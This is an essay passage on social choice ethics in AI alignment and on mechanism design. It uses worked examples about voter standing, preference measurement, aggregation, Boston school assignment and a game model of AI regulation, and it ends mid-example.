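An operator who compares several constitutions for a group of agents still has to pick one, and the choice affects other people. Many researchers would rather have AI systems follow the combined views of society, so that no operator or programmer imposes values on everyone else. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this approach social choice ethics and argues that it can't achieve this aim. Society has many combined views, and which one a system finds depends on what its designers decide beforehand. They must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

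Designers can't leave these decisions to the system, because the system needs them before it can produce any result. Elections have the same difficulty. Seth Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Voting theorists have mostly studied how to aggregate views, and AI researchers have concentrated on how to measure them. Standing, or whose views count, has had less attention, though it can reverse a result just as easily.

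### Drawing up the list of voters

Suppose five people share a self-driving car and vote on whether it should drive fast or economically. Fast driving wins by 3 to 2. Four other people live on the car's usual route and never use it, but they cross the road and breathe the air. If they vote too, and favour economical driving by 3 to 1, economical driving wins by 5 to 4. Nobody has changed their mind and both counts use majority rule, so the result differs only because of who votes.

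Car makers face this choice on a much larger scale. Seth Baum cites a test in which the per-mile energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13%, depending on how engineers programmed them. If the software learns its driving style from passengers, the maker has given standing only to passengers.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) describes two of the principles that political philosophers have proposed for deciding who has standing. The all-subjected principle gives standing to people who are subject to a decision, and the all-affected principle gives it to people whom the decision affects. The four neighbours are affected by the car's settings but not subject to them, so the two principles give different winners.

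Facts help to apply either principle. An engineer can measure how much exhaust reaches each house, but the measurements don't determine how much exhaust entitles a resident to a vote. Carbon dioxide from the car spreads around the planet, so the all-affected principle, taken literally, gives everyone alive a say in how five people get to work. It also covers people not yet born, who can vote only through proxies, so somebody has to choose the proxies and decide how many votes they get. If the neighbours don't vote, one proxy vote for Y on behalf of future residents produces a 3–3 tie, and two make Y win.

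AI agents add a complication because their owners can copy them. In the heating vote, 18°C led 22°C by four first choices to three. If every agent has a vote, one of the households that favour 22°C can run three copies of its agent instead of one and win the plurality count by 5 to 4. If agents only represent households, the building can solve this by counting households instead. That solution doesn't work in the case that worries Seth Baum, in which AI systems deserve standing in their own right. People would then have to either deny votes to AI systems entitled to them or accept that whoever makes the most copies wins.

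Often nobody deliberately decides who has standing. A company may survey its customers because it has their email addresses, and so exclude the neighbours without anyone judging that neighbours don't matter. By Mongin's test, no one has made a value judgement, but using the mailing list has had the same effect as one.

### Finding out what people think

Seth Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will register a preference for speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will register a preference for economy. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could claim that either measures her true view. If she is one of the three people who favoured X, the choice of method also reverses the vote among the five users.

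Studies that measure how much people care about the future have produced very different results. Economists express this as a discount rate, the percentage by which a gain or loss counts for less with each year of delay. In a review of 41 studies, the rates ran from −6% to infinity. At −6%, $1,000 of damage ten years from now counts as about $1,860 today. At 5% it counts as $614, and at an infinite rate as nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Seth Baum attributes much of it to their methods. An AI system that learned how much people care about the future could therefore reach almost any conclusion, depending on the method its designers chose.

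A more basic criticism is that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking alone loses the content of both. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also argues that preferences do not capture values.

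A record of someone's choices can leave out the reasons for them. Suppose the fast driver speeds only because her shift starts before her son's nursery opens. The record shows that she chose "fast rather than economical", but not why. If the nursery opens earlier next month, a system could predict that she will slow down only if it had been given her reason as well as her choices.

Tan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent values that people may be unable to trade against each other. A person may have no exchange rate between being a reliable colleague and protecting the climate, even though she has to choose how fast to travel every morning. A program that fits a number to those choices will produce an exchange rate anyway.

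Inferring preferences from behaviour also poses a mathematical problem. Researchers usually do it with the same kind of choice model as in reward learning, where β represents how consistently a person chooses what they value. The predicted choices depend only on the product of β and an option's value, U, so they stay the same if every U is doubled and β is halved, or if β and every U change sign. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a driver's choices alone whether she likes speed and usually picks what she likes, or hates speed and usually picks what she hates.

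Nobody believes the second description, and it is reasonable to assume that β is positive, but the data can't confirm this assumption about human rationality. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd alternatives. The scale of U causes more trouble in practice. A program that adds up several users' values needs an assumption about each user's β. If it uses the same β for everyone, it will assign stronger feelings to a careful chooser than to a distracted one who cares just as much.

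*The Specification Trap* (2025) also claims that behavioural data, even if measured perfectly, underdetermine what ought to be done, because of the gap between "is" and "ought". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives practical reasons for taking the gap seriously. People sometimes want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt to deprivation. A tenant who has spent her life in cold flats may vote for 18°C because she has never expected anything better, and her ballot looks the same as that of a neighbour who enjoys the cold.

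### The case for preferences

These criticisms show that preferences are not the same as values, but a designer may still have good reasons to use preferences. One is that they limit the designer's own discretion. An auditor can compare a car's behaviour with the record of what its passengers chose. If the designer instead claims to know what the passengers "really" value, the auditor has much less to check, and the designer can easily conclude that the passengers share the designer's values.

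Following people's preferences also respects their judgement about their own lives. The fast driver, unlike the designer, knows about the nursery. Gabriel doesn't think AI should follow preferences alone, but acknowledges that they help a system respond in real time, that the data are accessible and that economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

The usual alternative is to estimate what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Seth Baum doubts that more thought always helps. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children. Baum thinks reflection probably made Benatar's views worse, but that is itself a value judgement, and Benatar would reject it. Whoever builds a system to follow idealised views has to decide when to stop idealising, and is likely to stop when the results look sensible to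 them.

The defence of preferences is strongest for choices that mainly affect the person making them, such as the music in the car. It is weaker for the car's speed, because the neighbours bear some of the risk. It also doesn't help the tenant who has learned to expect a cold flat. The designer can show the driver both results and ask which the car should follow. Her answer is a third measurement, but at least she gives it knowing about the other two.

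Tan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Negotiation would take people's reasons into account, which a record of their choices doesn't. But somebody would still have to decide who has a stake and how to tell what they have agreed to.

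### Weighing reasons and counting people

A system can combine moral considerations as well as people's opinions, and it is easy to confuse the two. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call the first moral aggregation and the second social aggregation. (Kevin Baum and Seth Baum are different people, though they agree on a good deal.)

Their example is a program that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The table shows one way to score the two options, with a plus for each consideration that favours an option and a minus for each that counts against it.

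| Consideration | Remove the post | Keep the post |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| It is an important historical document | − | + |

Moral aggregation turns these marks into a verdict. Keeping the post wins by two pluses to one. If a program permits only options with at least two pluses, it must keep the post, but if any minus rules an option out, it can permit neither. The result also depends on how the programmer divides the considerations. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik associate the second and third with public access. A programmer who merged them would get a tie. Near-duplicate answers can change which answer wins in reward learning for much the same reason.

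Social aggregation would mean asking people whether to keep the post and combining their answers. Many researchers find this attractive because it seems to avoid the table. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that it only moves the moral weighing elsewhere, often out of sight. Each voter weighs the considerations privately, and the designers choose the question.

The choice of question can determine the outcome. Suppose three moderators agree that the post should stay only if the photograph is historically important and showing it does not seriously harm the woman in it, who is still alive.

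| | Important? | No serious harm? | Keep the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second moderator | Yes | No | No |
| Third moderator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the program counts the moderators' verdicts, it removes the post by 2 votes to 1. If it counts their votes on each of the two considerations and then applies their shared principle, it keeps the post. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma, and it arises even though each moderator is consistent. The designers have to decide whether the group should agree on its reasons or only on its conclusion.

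Social aggregation does relocate the moral weighing, but moving it can still be worthwhile. A thousand users have more power when they weigh the considerations themselves than when one programmer does it for them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they want designers to justify it as they would any other moral choice and to leave it open to challenge.

Some decisions should perhaps be left to individuals. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want a phone that hides nude photographs, and it would be odd to settle this by polling other phone owners. Amartya Sen proposed a condition he called liberalism, which gives each person the final say over some matters. He also proved that it can conflict with the principle that a group should follow a unanimous preference.

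Suppose Ann and Ben can have the photograph on Ann's phone only, on Ben's only, or on neither. Ann most wants it on neither phone, but would rather see it herself than let Ben see it. Ben thinks Ann is too sheltered, so he most wants her to see it, and he would rather see it himself than have it on neither phone. Ann has the final say over her own phone, so "neither" beats "Ann's only". Ben has the final say over his, so "Ben's only" beats "neither". But both rank "Ann's only" above "Ben's only", so the group's ranking is circular.

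Most people would break the circle by ignoring what Ann and Ben want for each other's phones. This is sensible, but it discards some of the measured preferences based on a judgement about which choices are a person's own business.

### The democratic answer

If the designers can't avoid these choices, they could let the public make them. Gabriel gives the best-known version of this argument. He starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful AI system would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles, not to find the true ones.

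He considers three ways of doing so. One is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are his main candidate. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most questions open. A right to bodily safety, for example, forbids reckless driving but doesn't help five people choose between a fast car and an economical one. Rights to goods and services give more guidance, but fewer people support them. Published codes of AI ethics also provide only limited common ground. One analysis of 84 documents found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but interpreted them very differently. Companies had also written more of the documents than any other group.

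Gabriel next suggests Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a passenger or a neighbour has reason to consider both. But the problem of standing recurs, because whoever runs the thought experiment must decide which positions are possible, and whether they include a child or someone born in 2150.

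The third way is to combine people's actual views. Gabriel prefers voting and public discussion to a system that continuously adds up preferences. He argues that voting can give a decision legitimacy. A principle may be well justified without anyone having agreed to it, and a vote can show that people have endorsed it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines how strong the case for democracy is, comparing democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts on ethics and other norms choose an AI system's rules. If we were certain which rules were right, we could justify them on that basis. Because we aren't, advocates of democratic approaches hope to justify the rules politically instead, on the grounds that the people affected had a say.

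Steingrüber and Baum treat reward learning as a technique for putting values into a system once somebody has chosen them, and therefore as compatible with either approach. Experts or the public could supply the labels, but fitting a reward model to them acts as an aggregation rule, so the technique isn't entirely separate from the question of who should decide.

One argument for democracy is that it produces better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time. If a hundred voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. As Steingrüber and Baum note, experts could also hold a vote and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, but many people turn to democracy because they doubt that there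 is one, or that anyone could identify it.

### Is an AI system's refusal coercion?

Steingrüber and Baum think coercion gives democrats a more promising argument. If an AI personal assistant refuses to order meat because its rules forbid it, the people who wrote the rules have restricted what its owner can do, and the owner never accepted those rules. This supports democracy over expert rule only if four claims are true: the rules can really coerce users, the coercion would be unjustified, a democratic decision would justify it, and experts could not prevent it or justify it in another way.

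Whether the assistant coerces its owner by refusing to buy meat depends on what else is available. If the owner can easily use a different assistant or walk to a butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket's decision not to sell meat. If everyone has to shop through the same assistant, the refusal is a serious restriction. Experts could therefore prevent coercion without a vote by ensuring that people can choose among assistants with different rules.

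This is a good answer for users, but it doesn't help anyone else. The four neighbours didn't choose the fast car, so they can't escape it by choosing another model. A wider choice of cars might even make things worse for them, since each passenger who wants speed could buy a fast one. The case for giving people a vote is therefore stronger for those who live with other people's AI systems than for users who can switch.

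Experts might also claim a justification of their own. Some philosophers recommend a rule for acting under moral uncertainty called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to order meat. Ordering is worth 1 if eating meat is acceptable and −5 if it is seriously wrong, and refusing is worth 0 either way. With a 10% chance that eating meat is wrong, ordering scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the assistant should order. With a 20% chance, ordering scores 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so it should refuse. The answer changes when the chance passes one in six.

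The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to supply the 20% and the −5. Gabriel objects that users of such a method would still have to convince others who think different moral views are likely to be right. An owner who puts the chance at 5% can accept the rule and still ask why the assistant should use somebody else's number.

The coercion argument has its own difficulty, because democrats say we are too uncertain about values to rely on experts, yet assume that coercion needs a justification, which is a claim about values. Steingrüber and Baum call this a tension rather than a contradiction, because people can be more certain of some values than of others. That seems right, since someone can have no idea whether eating meat is wrong and still be confident that strangers shouldn't control their shopping without a good reason.

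### Voting on who may vote

A vote can settle the car's speed, but it needs rules, and people may disagree about those too. Suppose someone proposes giving the neighbours a vote. The three users who want speed oppose the proposal, and everyone else supports it. The five users voting alone would reject it by 3 to 2, but all nine people voting together would accept it by 6 to 3. Each group would confirm its own right to decide, so another vote will not settle who should get to vote.

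Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A procedure has to meet certain standards to be recognisably democratic, such as giving people free and equal votes. These standards are themselves values, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. The results are justified only if the procedure is. Gabriel noticed the danger in 2020, when he wrote that questions about who should vote, and how, raise "the prospect of regress". He replied that no system for combining views will ever be perfect and that designing one is an art, which is true but doesn't settle whether the neighbours have a vote.

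Steingrüber and Baum don't think the regress problem is a decisive argument against democracy, and there is good reason to agree. Rule by experts faces the same regress, because somebody has to decide who the experts are, so the regress gives no reason to prefer it to democracy.

Starting points need not be equally arbitrary. Gabriel's is the conviction that people are free and equal. No procedure produced that value judgement, but people who disagree about cars, meat and photographs can all accept it. The democratic answer relies on a few widely shared values to settle disputes about others that aren't, so it is not neutral about values. A democrat can admit that someone who rejects equality has no reason to accept the result.

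A practical reply is to check whether the disputed rule changes the result. If the neighbours had split evenly, X would have won by 3 to 2 among the users and by 5 to 4 among all nine, and nobody would have needed to settle the neighbours' standing before starting the car. A modeller can test many combinations of electorate, survey method and voting rule, and report which results hold in all of them. This work is descriptive, but choosing which combinations to test is less neutral, because the modeller can nearly always find an electorate that reverses the result.

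Even a narrow electorate can change its mind. The men who enfranchised women had the power to refuse, and many had refused before, but arguments and protests eventually persuaded enough of them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik accordingly recommend procedures that state their assumptions and remain open to revision. Such procedures make a bad starting point less harmful, provided that the people it favours can't block every revision.

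Democratic procedures may also decide too little. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a minimum, such as a ban on AI systems that help murderers. Somebody would then have to write the remaining rules without authority to do so. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that some uses of AI may need a mixture of both approaches. For example, the public could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add to the list or veto items on it. But the veto would give experts the final say, so this mixture needs a defence against the democrats' original complaint.

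### Changing the views before counting them

So far the nine people's opinions have stayed fixed while others argued over how to count them, but anyone who wants a particular result can also try to change the opinions or the people who hold them. In his 2024 paper, Seth Baum defines manipulation very broadly, as any action that alters society's combined values in a way that suits whoever took it. By this definition, a philosophy teacher who persuades her students is a manipulator. The label is awkward because, as Baum accepts, the word sounds negative and some manipulation is good.

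He sorts manipulation by whether it affects the design of a system or its operation. Designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group the voters to suit themselves. In the car vote, Y leads by 5 to 4 among the nine people. But if the carmaker divides them into three groups of three and follows the majority of groups, X can win two groups by 2 to 1 and lose the third by 3 to 0, so the car drives fast.

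Once a system is in use, outsiders can interfere with what it measures. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, soon became obscene because a vocal minority kept teaching it obscenities. Seth Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have produced better results.

His most extreme example is murder. If a system follows the views of everyone alive, a group can get its way by killing its opponents. He argues that past killings already bias any count of living people's views. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and on future generations, and they would make up a much larger share of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them. A survey of everyone alive today would accurately describe current opinion, but a system that followed it would give the killers' descendants more influence because of the killings.

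People therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Seth Baum claims that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because it helps determine what those values are. The claim is convincing for any single count of those values. If a campaign of lies persuades two users to switch from Y to X, most people polled afterwards may well approve of the campaign.

But his own tests for bad manipulation show that the claim needs qualifying. One test is whether an existing social choice process opposes the act. If voters or their representatives have outlawed murder and bribery, then killing or bribing people to change a later result counts as bad manipulation by this test. The standard then comes from combined views, but from an earlier set that the manipulator hasn't altered.

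This test fails where no such process exists, so it can't settle whether killing opponents is wrong in a dictatorship whose laws never came from a vote. His next test is whether the act makes standing, measurement or aggregation better or worse. The campaign for women's suffrage passes if a better electorate includes women. But the test gives no reason to condemn murder if only living adults have standing, because the dead have lost theirs. To condemn the killings in the dictatorship, people need an ethical theory that doesn't depend on counting views. Earlier votes can supply a standard for later ones, but not for the first vote.

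Seth Baum suggests a hybrid remedy in which a system aims mainly at people's total wellbeing but follows their combined views wherever this would not reduce wellbeing significantly. This would limit the damage manipulators could do. But the designers would have to choose wellbeing as the standard, decide whose wellbeing it includes and say how large a reduction is significant. If they allowed only a 1% reduction, people's views would rarely matter, but a limit as high as 50% would rarely protect anyone.

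An easier option for the people in the car example is to agree which methods of persuasion to allow before anyone starts campaigning, while none of them knows whether a ban on lying will help or hurt their side. They would probably agree to ban lies and allow leaflets. But if only the five users take part, they may also agree to allow a campaign that keeps the neighbours from finding out about the vote.

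## What happens to political argument when a model becomes policy?

The car's users and their neighbours could argue about their voting rule because all nine of them could follow the count. Governments sometimes adopt rules that are much harder to follow, and economists may have designed them. Economists call this mechanism design. The designer starts with a goal and works backwards to rules under which people pursuing their own interests will achieve it. The $13 charge for bluffing in the bike market was a small example, because it made honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the other did.

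According to *Markets, market algorithms, and algorithmic bias*, economists used to think of markets as a spontaneous order, the opposite of something designed. Leonid Hurwicz helped change this by treating institutions as mechanisms that should align people's incentives with social goals. In *Design Choices*, Goldenfein, Viljoen and McGuigan (2021) write that mechanism design now has a pervasive influence on online life that few people notice. That could matter for political argument, because people who dislike a goal have to find it in the rules before they can object to it.

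### How Boston assigned children to schools

Boston's public schools are a good test because economists redesigned the city's assignment system and a critic later examined their work. Families ranked the schools they wanted. Each school gave priority to children with a sibling at the school or a home within walking distance, and a lottery broke ties.

Under the old rule, each school first considered only the children who had ranked it first, and admitted them in order of priority. Schools with places left then considered the children who had ranked them second, and so on, with every admission final.

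Suppose the Diaz, Evans and Ford families apply to three schools with one place each. All three prefer Hill, then Lake, then Park. Hill gives priority to Diaz, then Evans, then Ford. Lake gives priority to Evans, then Ford, then Diaz. If all three families rank the schools honestly, Hill admits the Diaz child, Lake admits the Evans child in the next round, and the Ford child goes to Park.

The Fords can do better by misreporting. They have no chance at Hill, so they rank Lake first. No one else does, so Lake admits their child in the first round. Because the Evanses answered honestly, their child then ends up at Park, despite having priority over the Ford child at Lake.

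Some Boston parents understood this, and at least one parents' group gave advice on how to rank schools. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found that many children who got none of their choices could have got one if their parents had ranked schools differently. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace the rule with one that economists call deferred acceptance.

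Under deferred acceptance, a school holds places provisionally. A rejected child applies to the next school on the family's list. That school compares the child with those it is already holding places for and keeps whoever has the highest priority. Admissions become final only when no rejected child has another school to try. If the Fords rank Lake first, Lake holds a place for their child only until Hill rejects the Evans child, who then applies to Lake and takes the place. The new rule is strategy-proof, meaning no family can do better by misreporting its preferences, whatever other families do.

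The school district's planning team argued that a strategy-proof rule would level the playing field for parents who didn't strategise or did it badly. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues subtitled their paper "Strategy-proofness as Equal Access". The rule gives families equal access in one sense, because it removes the advantage of knowing how to fill in the form. But the Evans child gets Lake because of priority, perhaps from living nearby. A family that can't afford a home near Lake can now rank schools honestly and still have a worse chance of getting in.

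### Two fair rules and one disputed swap

Boston could have chosen another strategy-proof rule, called top trading cycles. The difference matters when two families would like to swap places.

Suppose the Gray child has top priority at Hill but prefers Lake, while the Hale child has top priority at Lake but prefers Hill. A third child, Ito, also wants Hill most, and has priority there below Gray but above Hale. Deferred acceptance places Gray at Hill, Hale at Lake and Ito at Park. Top trading cycles swaps Gray and Hale, so both get the school they prefer, and Ito still goes to Park.

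Ito's parents could then complain that Hill had admitted a child with lower priority than theirs. Economists call this justified envy. Deferred acceptance rules it out, but it sometimes leaves two families with schools they would rather exchange. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, points out that no rule can guarantee a result that is both free of justified envy and Pareto-optimal for the students.

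The choice between the two rules depends on what a priority is for. If it protects a child from being passed over, Ito has a complaint, even though preventing the swap would not have got Ito into Hill. If families may trade priorities, Ito has no complaint. Li notes that a school priority is not legally anyone's private property. Boston chose deferred acceptance, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues discuss the reasons. So the redesign involved at least one value judgement that its designers knew about and wrote about.

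### The normative gap

The city also had aims that are not part of either rule. In the proposal for Boston's 1988 school choice plan, the superintendent said his overall goal was a high-quality, desegregated education for every student. Neither strategy-proofness nor the absence of justified envy measures quality or segregation. In the first example, one of the three children goes to Park under any assignment rule, so if Park is a bad school, a better rule can only change which child goes there.

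*The normative gap* (2019), by the economist Zoë Hitzig, is named after this distance between what policymakers want and what a formal design pursues. Hitzig explains the gap with a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theory is the study of what justice would require if circumstances were favourable and everyone complied with just rules. Non-ideal theory is the study of what to do when injustice already exists. She argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into effect.

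In school assignment, for example, the designers take families' rankings and schools' priorities as given and define a fair result in terms of them. That definition might be good if every family could live where it liked and travel to any school. But in a segregated city, priority for nearby children can carry segregation from housing into schools, and a family's ranking may reflect which schools its children can reach by bus.

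Suppose 100 families would all choose Hill, which has 60 places, but 40 of the families have no way of getting there. Those 40 rank Park first, so every family gets the school it ranked first. No family has justified envy or a reason to misreport its preferences, but the city has still not given those 40 children what the superintendent promised.

A gap of this kind is not an objection by itself, because no single policy serves all of a city's aims. A better assignment rule can be worth having even though it doesn't build any schools. Hitzig also claims that mechanism design may obstruct people's ways of criticising a policy and serve as a "technology of depoliticization". A father who says that no child should have to cross the city to reach a decent school is criticising the policy's aims. An official can answer that the rule is strategy-proof, which is true but doesn't address his complaint.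 To get a better answer, the father would have to restate the complaint in terms of rankings and priorities, and would lose part of it.

People outside economics sometimes encourage this. Harvard Magazine's *Economists debate the merits of school choice* (2016) says one goal of social science is to "inject rationality into public debates" otherwise moved by "particularist passions". But a mother who wants her son to attend the school at the end of the road is not irrational. The article also reports that research has produced divergent data on whether school choice works better than neighbourhood schools, so social scientists had not settled the factual question either.

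### Models that help to make themselves true

Hitzig also uses the concept of performativity from economic sociology. A model is performative if people's use of it helps bring about the situation it describes.

The theory behind deferred acceptance predicts that families will rank schools honestly. This would have been a poor description of Boston under the old rule. It was much more likely to be accurate once the city had adopted deferred acceptance and could tell parents that honesty was safe. The economists may therefore have helped to create the honesty that their theory predicted, an effect most people would welcome.

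Publishing a model's prediction can also make it false. If a newspaper had told every family in the first example that Lake was easy to get into, all three might have ranked it first, and it would no longer have been easy to get into.

Performativity is less welcome in Hitzig's argument, because a design can also influence what people think fairness is. If officials publish only the share of families who get their first choice, parents and head teachers may start to judge the system by that number. That change is harder to check than whether parents rank schools honestly. The algorithm's properties can't show whether it happened, so a researcher would need to compare how people argued at public meetings before and after 2005, including what they had stopped complaining about.

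### The designers' reply

Li gives the fullest reply on the designers' behalf. He accepts that designers want markets that work well, and that "well" expresses a value judgement. He proposes a division of labour that he calls informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions.

In Li's notation, f gives the consequences f(d) of each design d, and g turns a design and its consequences into intermediate judgements, such as "efficient but not private". Designers study both f and g. The final step, v, turns those judgements into a verdict on whether to adopt the design. Li leaves v to policymakers, the people affected and ethicists.

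Suppose two buyers in an auction each value an object at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. If the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, the seller gets $33.33 on average. If the seller also sets a minimum price of $50, that rises to $41.67. But the object goes unsold a quarter of the time, and the average value buyers get from it, before subtracting what they pay, falls from $66.67 to $58.33. The designer can report these figures without deciding whether the extra $8.34 for the seller is worth the loss in value.

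Li also argues that designers can settle some apparently ethical disputes by studying consequences. Someone may oppose a market in kidneys because they expect the price to be low and only poor people to sell. If the price turned out to be high and well-off people sold too, that person might change their mind. In Sen's terms, the original judgement was nonbasic, because it depended on those expectations. Nobody can have a duty to adopt an impossible design, so a policymaker who insists on both Pareto-optimality and no justified envy will have to give up one of them.

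Designers can respect a value without turning it into a quantity. Li mentions that Stanford's economics department lets graduate students choose their offices in turn. An auction would show who cared most about having a window, but it might damage the department's egalitarian norms, so the department rules out payments.

Li's own example also shows a weakness in his proposal. He imagines a policymaker called Solomon who consults two designers about an auction. They discuss revenue, efficiency and several kinds of fairness before Solomon remembers to tell them something neither had asked about, that one of the bidders needs the object for a medical device to treat his chronic illness. Solomon knew about the illness and could tell the designers, but in a real city the person who knows the most important fact may be a parent who has never met the economists.

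Designers also have to decide which ethical positions are reasonable and which features to formalise. Li admits that "reasonable" is hard to define, and he lists exploitation, privacy and individual liberty among the features that need more work. Until someone formalises a feature, a policymaker who asks for a table of trade-offs will probably get one that omits it. This is close to Hitzig's complaint, though Li treats this gap as a reason for designers to learn more ethics.

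Some designers have included inequality in their models. In *Redistributive allocation mechanisms*, Akbarpour et al. (2024) study a designer who maximises a weighted sum of revenue and people's gains, with weights that can differ from person to person. Suppose a rich applicant would pay up to $100 for a place on a course and a poor one would pay up to $40. If the college sells the place to the rich applicant for $40, the applicant gains $60 and the college receives $40. If it instead gives the place away by a lottery between the two, the rich applicant gains $50 on average and the poor one $20. When every dollar counts equally, the sale is better, with a total of $100 against $70. The lottery becomes better if a dollar gained by the poor applicant counts more than 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained by the rich applicant or the college.

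This makes the value judgement easy to find, which is an advantage over hiding it in the choice of rule. It helps less with a complaint about segregation, which concerns who learns alongside whom and can't be reduced to how much each family gains. Dworczak, who works on mechanism design himself, argues in *Inequality and Market Design* that the field has not responded enough to policymakers' concern with inequality.

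### What happened to the walk zones

A later episode in Boston is evidence for both Hitzig and the designers. The city reserved some places at each school for children in the school's walk zone, the area within walking distance. The order in which schools filled these places mattered nearly as much as the number reserved, which had seemed to be the important decision.

Suppose a school has 100 places and reserves half for neighbours. A hundred neighbours and a hundred outsiders apply, and everyone draws a number in a single lottery, with good and bad numbers spread evenly across both groups. If the school fills the reserved places first, the 50 neighbours with the best numbers take them. The other 50 neighbours all have bad numbers, so the 50 outsiders with good numbers take all the unreserved places. The school admits 50 neighbours and 50 outsiders, just as it would if nobody had priority.

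If the school fills the open places first, neighbours win 25 of them and then take all 50 reserved places, for a total of 75. In both cases, the official policy reserves half the places for neighbours.

Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, found a larger effect in the city's own data. Reversing the order covered almost three quarters of the difference between no neighbourhood priority and complete neighbourhood priority, compared with half in the example. They concluded that decisions about the order are inseparable from decisions about priorities. In the published version, *Reserve Design*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that filling reserved places later, or reserving more of them, never reduces the number of places the favoured group gets at that school.

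Hitzig's supporters can point out that the order in which places were filled had undermined a political decision without anyone intending it. A parent could have read the official priorities, fully understood them and still been wrong about their effect. Neighbours got less than the policy promised, although by Mongin's test nobody had judged that they should.

The designers' supporters can point out that economists found the problem and published it. Dur and colleagues report that this transparency led Boston to abandon neighbourhood priority in 2013. The city could instead have reversed the order and given neighbours what the policy seemed to promise. Boston had to decide how much proximity should matter, and the technical work had made that a political question again. The earlier redesign had a similar effect. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, fairness to families who didn't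 strategise was a critical argument in the decision to change the old rule, which many parents had found hard to understand.

On balance, the record suggests that formal design does not permanently close political argument. It does support a narrower version of Hitzig's claim, that people may need an expert before they can tell what there is to criticise. Because both episodes were about how to divide existing school places, they provide little evidence about whether parents who wanted better schools or less segregation found it harder to get a hearing. The city could make it easier for these parents to get a hearing by publishing, before each change, a forecast of how many children from each neighbourhood would attend its better schools.

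### A regulator and an AI company

Researchers in Boston could compare a design with its results, but most game models of AI regulation are at an earlier stage. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models a company and a regulator as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first, anticipating the follower's best reply, and the follower then responds.

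The company chooses a strategy π, covering investment, research and deployment, and the regulator chooses rules ω. The strategy determines μ(π), the quality of the company's AI in six respects (performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security). The rules impose a cost c(μ, ω). The company maximises its return J(μ(π), c(μ, ω)), and the regulator minimises a loss L(μ(π), ω).

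Zhang and colleagues want companies to lead in civil uses, such as recommending products, where they think mistakes do little harm. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, including medicine, finance and self-driving cars, and wherever an AI system's capability passes some threshold. They don't specify J or L or calculate an equilibrium, so the table uses an invented example to show what depends on these choices. It lists the company's payoff first.

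| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches fast | 10, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Company launches carefully | 7, 8 | 5, 6 |

If the regulator moves first and sets light rules, the company launches fast and the regulator's payoff is 3. If the regulator sets strict rules, the company launches carefully and the regulator's payoff is 6, so the regulator chooses strict rules. If the company moves first, it launches fast. By the time the regulator acts, many people depend on the product, so the regulator prefers light rules (a payoff of 3 rather than 1) and the company's payoff is 10. The order of moves therefore determines whether the launch is careful, which seems to support Zhang and colleagues' advice for dangerous uses.

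But the regulator's payoffs so far leave out harm to people abroad. Suppose this harm is 8 after a fast launch under light rules, 2 after a fast launch under strict rules, 1 after a careful launch under light rules and 0 otherwise. Including it in the regulator's payoffs changes the game.

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches fast | 10, −5 | 2, −1 |
| Company launches carefully | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |

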